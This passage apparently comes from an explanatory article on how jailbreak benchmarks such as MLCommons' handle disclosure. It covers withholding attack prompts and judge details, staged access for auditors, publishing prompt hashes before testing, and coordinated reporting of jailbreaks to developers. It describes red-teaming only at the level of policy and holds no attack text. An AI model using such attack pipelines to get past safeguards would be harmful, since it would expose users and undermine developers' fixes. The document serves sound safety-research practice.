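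Those arguments are weaker for some hazards and models. Maple and colleagues point out that specialized knowledge is a barrier to making weapons of mass harm, and that no one can centrally patch an open-weight model after its release. Publication also makes it harder to show that a model wasn't trained on the test.

MLCommons therefore treats each release as irreversible and assesses it by the worst realistic harm. It publishes each model's overall grade and resilience gap, but it reports results by hazard and attack type only as averages across models. It withholds the attacks' identities, the rewritten prompts, the code, and the judge's component models and instructions. It also withholds each model's results by hazard, because it can't yet give a margin of error that accounts for the judge's mistakes.

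The benchmark handles the conflict through staged access. The public sees an outline of the methods and the combined results, while authorized auditors and researchers can examine the full records under controlled conditions. So far, a member organization has reviewed the attack implementations. Outsiders can't check how much the rewriters contributed, so the value of staged access depends on how independent the reviewers are and whether they publish their conclusions.

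Researchers who withhold their prompts can make them easier to verify by publishing a hash of them before testing. A hash is a short code, calculated from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file. Reviewers can later use it to confirm that they have the prompts used in the study, while the public learns nothing useful about their content. Maiorano's project stores a hash for each prompt in its main test set.

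Developers also need the prompts to fix the weakness. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies, and proposes improvements based on disclosure practices in cybersecurity. A researcher could give the full pipeline to the developer first, then to reviewers, and publish the checklist and combined results once the developer has fixed the weakness. Reviewers would also need the saved replies and the target's exact version, because the attack may no longer work on the repaired model.
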